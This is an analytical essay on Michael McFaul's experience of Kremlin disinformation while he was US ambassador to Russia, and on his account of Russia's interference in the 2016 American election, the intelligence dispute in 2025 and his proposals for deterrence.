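# Michael McFaul on Russian disinformation and interference in democratic elections

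## How Russian state media made McFaul a target

Michael McFaul is an American political scientist at Stanford University who served as United States ambassador to Russia from January 2012 to February 2014. He grew up in Montana, first visited the Soviet Union as a student in 1983, and finished an Oxford doctorate on revolutionary movements in southern Africa in 1991. According to his CV (McFaul, 2026), he worked in Moscow in 1992 for the National Democratic Institute, a US-funded organisation that promotes democracy abroad. From 2009 he advised President Barack Obama on Russia at the National Security Council, where he helped design the "reset", a policy of seeking concrete agreements with Moscow on matters such as nuclear arms and sanctions on Iran. After his ambassadorship he returned to Stanford, where he led the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies for 11 years, by his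 account in *Reflecting on Progress*. He also became a newspaper columnist and television analyst, and since 2016 he has used those roles to argue about how Russia interferes in elections and how democracies should respond.

Disinformation is false or misleading material spread deliberately to deceive. "Information operation" is a broader term for an organised effort by a state or its proxies to influence opinion or behaviour, using true material, false material or both. McFaul encountered both in Moscow four years before the 2016 American election. The fullest short account is McFaul (2018), *The smear that killed the 'reset'*, an extract from his memoir *From Cold War to Hot Peace*. The Washington Post published the extract, which McFaul's website lists as *Putin needed an American enemy. He picked me*. Much of the story relies on his own account, though reporters in Moscow recorded a good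 part of it at the time.

### A culprit for the protests

In September 2011 Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, announced that he would run for president again the following March. In December his party, United Russia, won 49.3 percent of the vote in a parliamentary election, down from 64.3 percent four years earlier. Election monitors and ordinary voters used smartphones and social media to expose fraud, and the street protests that followed were the largest since 1991. According to McFaul, Putin reacted first with anger at a middle class he believed he had made rich, and then with fear, because the Arab Spring had just brought down rulers who had looked secure.

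Putin needed an account of the protests that would discredit the protesters and rally everyone else. A story about foreign funding would do both, and he had begun to tell one before McFaul arrived. In November 2011 he accused unnamed countries of giving Russians grants and instructions to influence the campaign, and in December he accused Secretary of State Hillary Clinton of giving the signal for the protests to begin.

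McFaul arrived in Russia on 14 January 2012. Three days later, visiting Deputy Secretary of State William Burns held two one-hour meetings at the embassy, one with civil society activists and one with opposition politicians. McFaul recalls being uneasy about the timing, but his staff replied that meeting both government and opposition was the administration's policy, and largely his own idea. Crews from NTV, a channel owned by the media arm of state-run Gazprom, filmed the guests coming and going, alongside members of the pro-Kremlin youth group Nashi. That evening a television report described the opposition as "receiving instructions" from the embassy, according to The Independent's *A frosty reception for new US ambassador to Russia*.

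Russian state media also used McFaul's scholarship against him. Sergei Markov, a pundit close to the Kremlin and a friend of McFaul's from the last Soviet years, had told The Moscow Times, in *McFaul Arrives to Keep 'Reset' Alive*, that McFaul's thesis on revolutions and later writings on spreading democracy would arouse suspicion. On Channel One, the commentator Mikhail Leontiev then told viewers that McFaul was no expert on Russia and specialised purely in promoting democracy. He linked the National Democratic Institute to American intelligence. Citing McFaul's 2001 book *Russia's Unfinished Revolution*, he asked whether McFaul had come to finish the job, a line IBTimes quoted in *McFaul to Russia as New U.S. Envoy, Receives Icy Reception*.

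In the Post essay, McFaul confirms that he worked at the institute but denies the intelligence link Leontiev alleged. He says he had met the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, his supposed friend, only once, in Washington. He also denies being a specialist in "color revolutions", the popular uprisings that toppled governments in Serbia, Georgia and Ukraine. That denial is weaker, because he had co-edited a book on Ukraine's Orange Revolution, taught a Stanford course on revolutions, and listed revolutions among his specialities in a 2012 interview with the Russian site Slon.ru. Leontiev was deceptive mainly in inferring a secret mission from this expertise.

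The charge that Washington paid the opposition also had some basis in fact. McFaul recounts telling Obama in December 2011 that it had been his idea to increase funding for Golos, a Russian election-monitoring group, and that he had cleared Clinton's criticism of the vote. He has always denied paying opposition parties, which is different from paying for election monitors. But in FRONTLINE's June 2017 interview, *Michael McFaul*, he conceded that the American position would not have sounded neutral to a candidate facing those protesters.

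In the same interview, McFaul said a top Kremlin official, an old acquaintance, had told him, "you are like manna from heaven for our campaign". He repeated the phrase in the Monterey Initiative in Russian Studies' oral history collection *The Ambassadorial Series* (2021), attributing it to one of Putin's closest advisers at the time. He did not name the speaker either time. In RFE/RL's *McFaul*, an interview from after his return to Stanford, he recalls a senior official telling him that the Kremlin needed an enemy for the election and that he was its poster child. According to the Post essay, Vladislav Surkov, a Kremlin campaign strategist, estimated that anti-American propaganda had gained Putin several percentage points.

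McFaul is the only witness to these conversations, but Markov made much the same point on the record in the spring of 2012, when he was a trustee of Putin. "They're using McFaul as a resource," he told the journalist Julia Ioffe (2012) in *The Undiplomat*, adding that it would be a sin not to. His remark is the best evidence for the motive, since it came from Putin's own camp and predates McFaul's published accounts.

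It is less certain whether the Kremlin planned the campaign before McFaul arrived. He infers that it did from the research behind Leontiev's segment, and embassy staff told him that Channel One would not have attacked a new ambassador without senior approval. However, his accounts of the timing differ. In the essay, he says Leontiev's segment aired on 17 January, the day of the embassy meetings, but in the 2021 oral history he describes a 25-minute attack that aired the night before his first day in the office. The Independent reported that the attack came within 48 hours of his starting work, which fits the essay better.

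### What the campaign consisted of

Some of the techniques altered McFaul's words. On NBC's *Meet the Press*, as the Washington Free Beacon reported in *Obama-Era Ambassador to Russia*, he said propagandists spliced his writing to remove the word "not", which reverses a sentence's meaning. He gave no example there, but the Post essay describes a related case. In February 2012 someone secretly recorded his remarks to board members of the U.S.-Russia Business Council at a Moscow hotel, then edited the tape to suggest an American plan to discredit Putin's coming victory.

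State media also used images against McFaul. He told NBC that broadcasters showed the back of a head at a rally as if he were there co-ordinating it. In CNN's *Democracy versus autocracy* (2018), he described a composite that put his head on another person's body, so that he appeared to be campaigning for Navalny. He maintains that he never attended a demonstration as ambassador. NTV used real footage of opposition leaders entering the embassy. Its programmes, including "Help From Abroad" and "The Anatomy of Protest", combined that footage with narration about money and orders. McFaul says one such clip had an audience of more than 700,000 within days.

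The claim that McFaul funded the opposition ran through all of this. The Christian Science Monitor's *Moscow Ambassador McFaul's 'reset' with Kremlin stumbles* reported that by April 2012 television was convincing viewers that he was the protest movement's main financial backer and key organiser. McFaul told WNYC Studios in 2014 that the embassy had denied "200,000 times" that it was paying the opposition. He recalled that the response was a calendar called "McFaul's Girls", with a different opposition figure for each month. McFaul's recollection is the only evidence for the calendar, the missing "not" and the back of the head.

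Nobody has publicly identified who made two of the most damaging items. On 11 February 2012 a YouTube video showed passers-by in Moscow comparing photographs of McFaul and a convicted paedophile, and ended by declaring McFaul a paedophile. Google removed it after the embassy complained, but it reappeared. Ioffe mentioned the accusation that May and attributed it to online tormentors. On presidential election day, 4 March, a fake Twitter account criticised the conduct of the vote before polls had closed. Its creator had replaced the final lowercase L in "McFaul" with a capital I, which looks almost identical on screen. McFaul at first suspected a member of his own staff. *Fake US Envoy's Tweets Spark Ire In Russia* (Associated Press, 2012) attributed the account to an unnamed internet user and reported an indignant response from the presidential aide Arkady Dvorkovich, who later tweeted his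 relief. The hoax fooled a presidential aide, which is some evidence against central direction, although state media still used it.

Independent evidence is strongest for the physical harassment. NTV crews kept turning up at McFaul's appointments, even private ones. Jill Dougherty, who conducted the 2021 interview, remembered watching a reporter wait for him and thinking that NTV had planned the encounter. In late March 2012 McFaul lost his temper outside a human rights group's office and called Russia a "wild country", and he suggested on Twitter that NTV was reading his email and listening to his calls. The State Department said it was concerned for his safety. NTV's spokeswoman told Ioffe that the channel relied on a broad network of informants and did not hack phones or email.

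Russian officials blamed McFaul. President Dmitry Medvedev called meetings with the opposition routine, but warned McFaul to remember that he was on Russian soil. In May 2012 McFaul told Moscow students that Russia had "bribed" Kyrgyzstan to close an American air base, and that Washington had offered a bribe too. The Foreign Ministry accused him of spreading falsehoods, and Putin's adviser Yury Ushakov mocked him for apologising after each of his "public antics", as Nikolaus von Twickel (2012) reported in *McFaul Faces Kremlin Scorn Once Again*. An analyst at the Carnegie Moscow Center told von Twickel that the bribe was common knowledge but not something an ambassador should mention.

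Some observers outside the government also partly blamed McFaul. Ioffe found career American diplomats appalled that an ambassador would argue in the street with a television reporter. The Moscow Times' *Farewell, Ambassador McFaul* described a Kremlin smear campaign and a newcomer who walked into its trap within days. Dmitri Trenin's *The McFaul Experience* (2014) treated McFaul's departure as a symbol of mismatches on both sides. These criticisms concern McFaul's diplomacy more than the disinformation, since Leontiev's broadcast came months before the remark about bribes.

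### Why denial did not work

McFaul fought back from the start. In February 2012 an RT columnist accused him of having sent Navalny to Yale to groom a revolutionary. McFaul called this a lie in a tweet to RT's editor-in-chief, Margarita Simonyan, and asked on Facebook whether a broadcaster must correct factual errors in opinion pieces. Simonyan pointed to a disclaimer that the column did not necessarily express RT's views, according to Jonathan Earle's *McFaul Epitomizes Embrace of Social Media* (2012). McFaul also gave interviews to the outlets willing to interview him. Obama intervened too. According to the Post essay, he told Medvedev at a summit in South Korea in March 2012 to stop harassing McFaul. On NBC, McFaul said Obama had raised it with Putin one-on-one, but did not say on what occasion. McFaul said of all these efforts that "we were ineffective".

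The simplest reason is that national television carried the accusation to the whole country, while those channels eventually banned McFaul and left him with Twitter, Facebook, the small opposition channel Dozhd and the radio station Ekho Moskvy. In the oral history he called it an "asymmetrical fight", and he told WNYC that rebuttal felt like dropping pebbles in the ocean. By his account, the campaign also targeted poorer, less educated and less urban voters, who probably were not reading an American ambassador's tweets. He had a large online following, and most of the comments under the Facebook post about RT supported him, but the Kremlin had little need to persuade the people he was winning over.

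McFaul had to repeat the word "paedophile" to deny being one, and he told CNN that even saying it suggested there might be something in it. The embassy needed hours to explain the fake account, and by then the story had run. Such material also stayed online after it was denied or corrected. In May 2018 he estimated that the paedophile slur had three or four million hits on Yandex, the Russian search engine.

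McFaul cites opinion polls to measure the damage. Favourable views of the United States in Russia peaked at 62 to 65 percent in 2010 and had fallen into the teens by the time of the 2014 WNYC interview. He argued that only the editorial line of state media had changed, not American policy. The polls are weaker evidence for this than he suggests, because by then the two governments were also in open confrontation over Ukraine.

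McFaul has changed his mind about whether the Kremlin believed its own accusations. At first he believed Medvedev and others, who had promised that the attacks would fade after the election. The NTV crew's ambushes did stop after a formal American complaint and Putin's inauguration in May 2012, he told Ioffe, but by his account the narrative continued for the rest of his posting. He left convinced that Putin sincerely believed the CIA was paying the opposition, a shift that The Washington Times (2018) also noted in its review of his memoir. If he is right, denials from the accused could not have helped, and the election explains the campaign's timing better than its theme.

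The 2012 propaganda campaign had a single definite message, that America was paying for the protests, and it was meant to help win a vote. This fits poorly with McFaul's generalisation, made to CNN, that Russian propagandists, unlike their Soviet predecessors, are not trying to win an argument and want only to show that there is "no truth anywhere".

### After the embassy

In 2014 the Kremlin put McFaul on a list of Americans barred from entering Russia, in retaliation for US sanctions over Ukraine. At the Helsinki summit in July 2018, Putin asked Donald Trump to let Russian investigators question several Americans. On 17 July Russia's Prosecutor General announced that McFaul was among them and said the questioning was part of an investigation into the investor Bill Browder, a prominent critic of Putin. Trump's press secretary, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, told reporters that Trump had called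 the proposal an "interesting idea" and would discuss it with his team. On 19 July she announced that he disagreed with it. Shortly afterwards, the Senate voted 98 to 0 for a non-binding resolution against making any current or former diplomat or other government employee available for Russian questioning.

Russian media again quoted McFaul selectively after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Lessons learned. How not to squander Ukraine's chance*, an interview dated 14 July 2022, he advised Ukrainians on reform and on deterring the next war. He also complained that many Americans, including some scholars, share Putin's view that Russians and Ukrainians are practically one people. He called the survival of Russian imperial narratives dangerous and proposed a programme to teach the world Ukrainian history. News.ru, Gazeta.ru and various Telegram channels reported that American scholars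 support Putin's ideas about Ukraine.

Veridica's *WAR PROPAGANDA*, a fact-check from Romania, traced how such an article works. The headline implies support for everything Russia is doing in Ukraine, the next paragraph narrows this to the idea of historical unity, and the reader learns only halfway down that the subject is history and not the war. As with the deleted "not", the words were McFaul's and the omission changed their meaning. *Fake US scientists support Putin's ideas*, from the Ukrainian media monitor Detector Media, counted the article as one of several such cases. In an earlier one, a Russian commentator turned an article about American firms lobbying for Ukraine into a story about "schemes" and cast McFaul as President Volodymyr Zelensky's unofficial adviser. McFaul told the fact-checkers at StopFake that he held no such role and gave advice when asked.

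## How McFaul explains the 2016 operation and its effect

McFaul's fullest account of the 2016 American presidential election is the opening chapter of *Securing American Elections* (2019), a Stanford report that he edited. He wrote the chapter with Bronte Kass, who also helped him edit the report. Most of the chapter's facts come from Robert Mueller, the special counsel whom the Justice Department appointed in May 2017 to investigate Russian interference. McFaul and Kass also explain what Vladimir Putin wanted and judge which parts of the operation mattered.

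### What Putin wanted

McFaul and Kass attribute four motives to Putin: discrediting American democracy, hurting Hillary Clinton, helping Donald Trump, and spreading the ideology that McFaul calls Putinism. The wish to discredit American democracy came first, before Trump was a serious candidate. Putin had resented Western criticism of his autocratic rule for years and wanted to cast doubt on an American election in return. Trump suited the plan once his candidacy became serious, because he was already attacking the system as unfair and later warned that the vote would be rigged.

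In 2016, Putin still held Clinton's criticism of Russia's 2011 parliamentary election against her. She also supported more sanctions on Russia and a stronger NATO, while Trump promised to look into lifting sanctions and recognising Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea from Ukraine. McFaul and Kass conclude that it was "very rational" for Putin to want Trump to win. At the Helsinki summit in July 2018, Putin said he had wanted this because Trump talked about normalising relations.

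McFaul had set out much of this alone in March 2019, in his written testimony for the House Intelligence Committee's *Putin's Playbook* (2019), where he put more weight on revenge and sanctions. He argued that even a friendly president would have found it hard to break up NATO or recognise Crimea, but would have had considerable authority to lift sanctions on Russian people and companies. He cited estimates of what sanctions had cost the Russian economy, from 1.5 percent in 2014 alone to as much as 6 percent since then.

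Putinism is the broadest of the four motives and the hardest to test. Putin presents himself as the defender of conservative, Christian and sovereign values against a decadent liberal West. McFaul told the House Intelligence Committee that he would describe the same contest as autocracy, corruption and state control of the economy against democracy, free markets and the rule of law. He argued that the contest takes place mainly within countries, where Putin courts sympathisers such as Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Marine Le Pen in France. Many of the tools Putin uses abroad resemble those he uses at home, including state media and favours to loyal businessmen.

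In *Putin, Putinism and the Domestic Determinants of Russian Foreign Policy*, McFaul (2020) turned this into a general theory, arguing that nobody can fully explain Russia's interventions abroad without considering Putin himself, his ideas and Russia's autocratic institutions. The title of his March 2025 article in The Atlantic, *The Tragic Success of Global Putinism*, indicates that he thinks the export of Putinism has succeeded.

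A rival explanation is that Putin uses conservative ideas when they are useful and is not committed to spreading them. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason remarked that Putin makes a convenient bogeyman, but accepted that Russia does support authoritarian nationalists in Europe. Russian operatives sometimes cultivate far-left groups too, which is easier to explain as an attempt to weaken rivals than as an attempt to spread conservatism. This is consistent with McFaul's theory, since he says that Putin both courts allies and weakens opponents.

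The 2016 operation cannot establish which of the four motives was behind it, because all four would have led to much the same actions. One small clue is that in November 2016, after Trump had won, a Russian-linked group organised an anti-Trump protest in Manhattan that drew between 5,000 and 10,000 people. The protest fits the aim of dividing Americans much better than the aim of helping Trump.

McFaul and Kass also state as fact that Putin "greenlighted" the efforts to help Trump. Three months earlier, in a note to his testimony to the House Intelligence Committee, McFaul had written that nobody had discovered evidence of Putin's direct involvement in approving the campaign. He offered only his own assessment that Russian officials would not have violated American sovereignty so blatantly without Putin's consent. That inference is reasonable for such a centralised state.

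### How the operation worked

Hack-and-leak, which McFaul also calls doxing, means stealing private documents and publishing them to cause political damage. The thieves in 2016 were officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence. According to McFaul and Kass, the GRU sent hundreds of deceptive emails to Clinton campaign staff and volunteers to get into their accounts, and stole tens of thousands of emails from her campaign chairman, John Podesta. By April, the GRU had used one employee's stolen password to enter the network of the committee that supports Democratic candidates for the House. On 18 April it crossed from there into the network of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the party's governing body, where it compromised more than 30 computers, including the mail server.

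From June the GRU published documents through DCLeaks and Guccifer 2.0, two identities it had invented. To reach more people, it also passed many of them to WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes secret documents. On 6 July WikiLeaks asked Guccifer 2.0 for anything on Clinton before the Democratic convention, saying that conflict between her and her defeated rival Bernie Sanders would be "interesting". The emails WikiLeaks released supported a story that the DNC had treated Sanders unfairly. His supporters booed Clinton's name at the convention, and the DNC's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, resigned. On 7 October The Washington Post published a recording of Trump talking about women in graphic terms. Less than an hour later, WikiLeaks released the first of Podesta's emails.

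These leaks were powerful because the documents were real. The deception was mainly in hiding who had stolen them, so this was an information operation but mostly not disinformation. McFaul and Kass accept that the spying was normal, but they call it unprecedented that a foreign government then published American politicians' data to sway an election.

RT and Sputnik, Russian state-controlled outlets aimed at foreign audiences, operated openly. RT claimed in YouTube clips, for example, that the same money funded Clinton and the Islamic State group, and Sputnik tweeted the hashtag #CrookedHillary. McFaul and Kass say that RT appeared in 85 million American households, a number McFaul attributed to RT itself in his testimony to the House Intelligence Committee. That is the number of homes whose cable package included the channel, not the number that watched it.

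The Internet Research Agency (IRA) was a St Petersburg company funded by Putin's associate Yevgeny Prigozhin. By the summer of 2016 its US department had 80 to 90 employees, who posed as American Tea Party activists, Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of immigration. McFaul and Kass report that Facebook found 470 IRA accounts, which had made 80,000 posts between January 2015 and August 2017. The posts reached at least 29 million Americans and possibly 126 million. The IRA also bought more than 3,500 advertisements for about $100,000. In its first known advertisement endorsing Trump, in April 2016, the IRA asked for photographs of young supporters under the hashtag #KIDS4TRUMP. Twitter identified another 3,814 IRA accounts.

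The IRA also staged rallies from abroad. Its staff would announce an event, recruit a real American to co-ordinate it, contact the American press and share photographs afterwards.

The figures for reach are easy to misinterpret. The 80,000 posts include those from the nine months after the election, and the 126 million figure counts people who might have seen at least one post over about two years. McFaul and Kass also equate 70 million weekly impressions in October 2016 with 70 million people. An impression is a single showing of a post, so the number of people could have been much smaller.

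Russians also approached Trump's campaign directly. McFaul and Kass cite one count of 19 meetings between Russians and 12 campaign officials and associates during the campaign and transition. In late April 2016 a London-based professor, Joseph Mifsud, told the campaign adviser George Papadopoulos that Russia had "dirt" on Clinton in the form of thousands of emails. On 9 June Trump's eldest son, his son-in-law and his campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, met the Russian lawyer Natalia Veselnitskaya. The campaign expected damaging information about Clinton, but Veselnitskaya could not support her allegations and then complained about American sanctions. Manafort also had his deputy give internal polling data to a long-time business associate, Konstantin Kilimnik, and expected it to reach a Russian oligarch.

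Mueller did not establish that the Trump campaign conspired with Russia. McFaul and Kass call the reasons for the meetings a mystery, and suggest that even the suspicion the meetings caused helped Putin by delegitimising Trump's team. This suggestion is hard to test because it implies that Putin gained whether the contacts helped or hurt Trump.

The probing of election systems disturbed McFaul and Kass most. A Homeland Security official testified that Russian government hackers had potentially targeted networks in 21 states. Around June 2016, GRU officers exploited a flaw in the website of the Illinois elections board and copied data on thousands of voters from a database of millions. They also got into the computers of a Florida county government. Nobody has found evidence that they changed any votes, and McFaul and Kass suggest that a warning from President Barack Obama may have deterred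 Putin from going further.

Although McFaul and Kass are alarmed about election systems, they rank hack-and-leak first for its impact in 2016. The leaks set Sanders's supporters against Clinton's and reinforced a wider story that she was corrupt and insincere. Trump used them in his campaign, mentioning WikiLeaks more than 160 times in the last month by one count. American newspapers and broadcasters covered the emails heavily, so the leaks reached people who never saw an IRA page. McFaul and Kass also cite evidence from Kathleen Hall Jamieson's *Cyberwar* that fewer people considered Clinton qualified after the Podesta emails came out.

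### Whether it changed the result

McFaul and Kass call Russia's role in the outcome "only marginal" and say that nobody can measure it precisely, but they find it implausible that Russia had no role at all. Even a marginal influence could have decided the election, because Trump won the presidency by carrying Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by about 78,000 votes in total. The same is true of every other small influence on the vote, including the FBI's announcements about its investigations, which McFaul and Kass also mention, so the narrow margin is not evidence that Russia's influence was decisive.

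In 2018 Newsweek ran an interview with McFaul under a headline saying that Putin "obviously" helped Trump win. That sounds much more certain than "impossible to prove", the phrase he and Kass used in 2019, although editors usually write headlines, and a person can help a candidate win without deciding the result.

McFaul and Kass offer three correlations they think are telling. In surveys after the election, 12 percent of Sanders's primary voters said they had voted for Trump. That figure does not show how many of them would have voted for Clinton without the leaks.

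The second correlation concerns turnout, which Russian accounts tried to lower among African-Americans. McFaul and Kass report that Democratic turnout in some swing states, especially among African-Americans, fell from 66.2 percent in 2012 to 59.6 percent in 2016. Those percentages closely match the Census Bureau's national estimates for all Black voters, so they are weak evidence about swing states. The fall also has domestic explanations. Obama, the first Black president, was no longer on the ballot, many voters disliked both candidates, and some states had tightened their voting rules. Wisconsin, for example, required photo identification for the first time in a presidential election.

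The third correlation involves Jill Stein, the Green Party candidate, whom Russian accounts promoted. In all three decisive states, she won more votes than Clinton's margin of defeat. The last column below shows the share of Stein's voters Clinton would have needed to tie if the rest had stayed home.

| State | Trump's lead over Clinton | Votes for Stein | Share Clinton needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
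| Wisconsin | 22,748 | 31,072 | 73% |
| Michigan | 10,704 | 51,463 | 21% |
| Pennsylvania | 44,292 | 49,463 | 90% |

Clinton needed to win all three states, so it matters little that she needed only a small share of Stein's voters in Michigan. Winning more than 90 percent of them in Pennsylvania would have been hard, because they had rejected both main parties. Russia would also have to be the reason they chose Stein. In Wisconsin, Stein won about four times as many votes as in 2012, a gain of roughly 23,000, and Russia would have had to divert nearly all of those extra votes from Clinton. Russia is therefore very unlikely to have decided the election through Stein alone. A smaller effect could still have added to lower turnout or to defections to Trump, but the figures do not show that Russia moved any votes to Stein.

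Researchers have better evidence on the IRA's tweets. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the election. The polling company YouGov recorded afterwards how they had voted. The researchers then matched the answers to the posts in each person's feed, to test whether people with more exposure to IRA tweets had moved further towards Trump.

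They found no such relationship. One percent of users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and strong Republicans, who were already likely to support Trump, saw about nine times as many IRA tweets as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 IRA posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Eady and colleagues estimated that exposure lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78.

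Eady and colleagues compare their results with Trump's 0.77-point lead in Wisconsin, which they wrongly call his narrowest, since Michigan was closer. The comparison also needs adjusting because the estimate covers only Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults. Across the whole electorate, the top of the interval shrinks to less than 0.2 points. If all those votes came from Clinton, the margin would move by about 0.3 points, enough to flip Michigan but not Wisconsin or Pennsylvania.

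The study weakens the case that the IRA's huge audience figures translated into votes, but it is observational, so unmeasured differences between users could hide an effect. It also does not test the IRA's activity on other platforms or, as Eady and colleagues point out, hack-and-leak, which McFaul and Kass think mattered most. Their best evidence on the leaks is still the October fall in Clinton's ratings. But on 28 October the FBI told Congress that it was examining newly found emails related to its Clinton inquiry, and the effect of the leaks is hard to separate from the effect of that announcement.

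### The 2025 challenge to the intelligence assessment

In January 2017 the US intelligence agencies published an assessment in which they judged that Putin had ordered an influence campaign to undermine faith in American democracy and harm Clinton, and that he clearly preferred Trump. McFaul and Kass cite the assessment on that last point. Trump's second administration attacked it in July 2025.

Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, released a first set of files on 18 July. CBS News reported that they included emails and part of a President's Daily Brief. Her office, ODNI, alleged in *New Evidence of Obama Administration Conspiracy to Subvert President Trump’s 2016 Victory* (2025) that Obama and his officials had "manufactured and politicized intelligence". It said that before the election, analysts had consistently judged that Russia was probably not trying to influence the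 vote by cyber means. According to talking points from 7 December 2016, no foreign cyberattack on election infrastructure had altered the result. After a White House meeting two days later, officials commissioned a new assessment. Gabbard said that it contradicted the earlier ones and relied on the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia.

Much of this supposed contradiction comes from conflating hacking vote counts with publishing stolen emails to influence voters. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Response to DNI Gabbard’s Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025) made this point, noting that the Obama administration had said all along that it had no evidence of altered votes. Moore and Sherman's fact-check for PolitiFact (2025) also traced Gabbard's argument to the finding that Russia did not alter votes. The Washington Times (2025),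 which was more sympathetic to her case, found one misleading conclusion in her press release.

House Intelligence Committee Democrats replied that several reviews had found the dossier played no part in the assessment's conclusions, although officials did attach a summary of it to the classified version. Earlier in July, CIA director John Ratcliffe had published a review of the agency's work on the assessment and accused Obama officials of manipulating intelligence. But NPR's *Trump's spy chief claims the Obama administration 'manufactured' intel on Russia* (2025) reports that the review itself called the conclusions "defensible" while recommending stricter compliance with CIA standards.

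Gabbard released more documents on 23 July. CBS News' *Gabbard releases more Russia documents, prompting concerns over intelligence sources* quoted her claim that officials had knowingly promoted a lie that Russia "helped President Trump win". The 2017 assessment explicitly made no judgment about Russia's effect on the election result. Its finding that Putin aspired to help Trump's chances was more open to argument, since the CIA and FBI held it with high confidence but the National Security Agency with only moderate confidence.

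Most of McFaul's account would stand without the assessment. He takes most of his facts about the hacking and the IRA from Mueller, and he and Kass also quote Putin on his own preference. House Intelligence Committee Democrats noted that the Senate Intelligence Committee, then under Republican control, reaffirmed the assessment in a bipartisan report in 2020.

McFaul has published no obvious reply to Gabbard, and none of the titles of his 2025 Substack posts mentions the dispute. He comes closest in an October 2026 essay, *Trump’s Capitulation to Putin Is Undermining U.S. National Security*. In it he recalls with dismay that Trump questioned the agencies' finding of Russian interference while standing beside Putin in Helsinki, but he does not discuss the documents Gabbard released.

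## What McFaul wants governments and platforms to do

### Making interference costly

McFaul's policy argument starts with deterrence, which means discouraging attackers by making them expect to lose more than they would gain. He thinks the Obama administration did too little of it. On 7 October 2016, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence publicly blamed the Russian government for the stolen emails. McFaul told FRONTLINE in 2017 that the statement was right in substance but that officials had barely promoted it. When he worked at the White House, he said, the staff would have briefed journalists the night before and put people on television. He accepted that his friends in the administration had no good options, because Trump would have accused them of politicising the election.

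The Trump recording and the first Podesta emails came out that afternoon and overshadowed the statement. Briefings the night before could have put the accusation in that morning's papers, so McFaul's complaint about publicity has some merit.

He was harsher about Obama's response after the election, when politicising the vote was no longer a worry. On 29 December Obama expelled 35 Russian officials, closed two Russian compounds, and sanctioned two intelligence agencies, four GRU officers and three companies. McFaul said the punishment "did not fit the crime". He wanted larger sanctions that reached people close to Putin.

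Obama personally warned Putin in September 2016, and McFaul and Kass think this may have protected election day. The evidence for this is thin, since Putin may never have planned to disrupt the voting. The warning also did not stop the rest of the operation. The Podesta leaks began a month later, and in November GRU officers sent malicious emails to more than 120 accounts used by Florida county election officials.

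McFaul argues that Trump undermined deterrence by denying the attack. He told FRONTLINE that Trump seemed to fear that admitting the interference would make his victory look illegitimate, but that denying it only made people more suspicious. In September 2018, he told the Senate Banking Committee that Trump's Russia policy differed from his administration's (*Michael McFaul's testimony to Congress on Russian sanctions*, McFaul 2018). He argued that Trump's praise of Putin kept Moscow hoping it could escape sanctions without changing its behaviour.

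McFaul wanted Congress to limit the president's discretion by specifying sanctions in advance that would take effect automatically if Russia interfered again, as the proposed DETER Act would have done. He also wanted each sanction tied to a particular act, so that Russia would know how to get it lifted. When the Treasury sanctioned Russian businessmen in April 2018, it cited everything from Crimea to cyber-attacks, and McFaul objected that the businessmen could not tell what they were supposed to press the Kremlin to change. According to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency, he wanted Congress to merge the best parts of several bills and send the result to Trump before the November midterms.

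McFaul conceded that sanctions had not visibly changed Putin's conduct, but argued that crimes deserve punishment even when it deters nobody, and that nobody can count the attacks Putin decided against. He also asked why Russian officials worked so hard to lift sanctions if they were ineffective. Those efforts show that sanctions hurt, but not that they hurt enough to deter. McFaul said the real test would come in 2020. In an assessment declassified in March 2021, US intelligence agencies found that Putin had authorised operations to help Trump and denigrate Joe Biden, but, unlike in 2016, they saw no persistent Russian attempt to get into election systems.

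Congress did not pass the DETER Act. On 12 September 2018 the White House announced an executive order on sanctions for election interference. Mike Crapo, the committee's chairman, described it in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-378*. The order left much to the administration's judgement. A witness from the think tank CNAS (2018) testified the same day and criticised the powers then under consideration for being discretionary, given Trump's mixed signals. Even the DETER Act would have left some discretion, because its sanctions depended on a finding by the Director of National Intelligence. Gabbard's attack on the 2017 assessment shows that a director may reject such a finding.

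Automatic punishment also needs reliable evidence about who did what. McFaul (2020) opened his July House testimony, *Exposing and Demanding Accountability for Kremlin Crimes Abroad*, with press reports that Putin had paid Taliban fighters to kill American soldiers. In the excerpt that the Freeman Spogli Institute published as *Michael McFaul Testifies on Russian Threat to the U.S* (2020), he said more needed to be learned, but argued that flimsy intelligence rarely reached the President's Daily Brief. In April 2021, the Biden administration disclosed that U.S. intelligence agencies had only low to moderate confidence in the story.

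In the Stanford report's chapter on deterrence, Herbert Lin, Chris Painter and Andrew Grotto also want a credible commitment in advance, including mandatory sanctions, and they call an unenforced red line the worst outcome of all. They say the response should come quickly, threaten something the interfering country values, and end when the interference ends. It could involve trade, immigration, or the publication of true information about Russian leaders' corruption. They would rather act with allies, but doubt that jointly "naming and shaming" an attacker achieves much unless the allies also impose penalties.

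They also want to disrupt attackers continuously. US Cyber Command reportedly knocked the IRA offline on the day of the 2018 midterms. Lin, Painter and Grotto call this a good start but too little and too late, because propaganda works over months. The Moscow Project's *Our Elections are Still Vulnerable to Russian Interference* (2019) quotes the cyberwarfare scholar Thomas Rid, who called the operation "more of a pinprick". In July 2019, Senator Lindsey Graham asked FBI director Christopher Wray whether everything done so far had failed to deter Russia enough, and Wray said yes, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Intent on Interfering With US Elections, FBI Director Says* (2019).

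Lin, Painter and Grotto argue that Russia is counting on the fear that countermeasures would lead to retaliation and escalation, and that doing nothing encourages more attacks. They want the US government to ask intelligence agencies to predict Russia's reaction to each measure, to deliver some threats privately so that Putin could back down without embarrassment, and to keep a US-Russian cyber hotline working. Their argument is a good reason not to treat inaction as safe, but it doesn't show that retaliation would be mild. They acknowledge that scholars know much less about deterring covert and cyber operations between nuclear powers than about deterring nuclear war.

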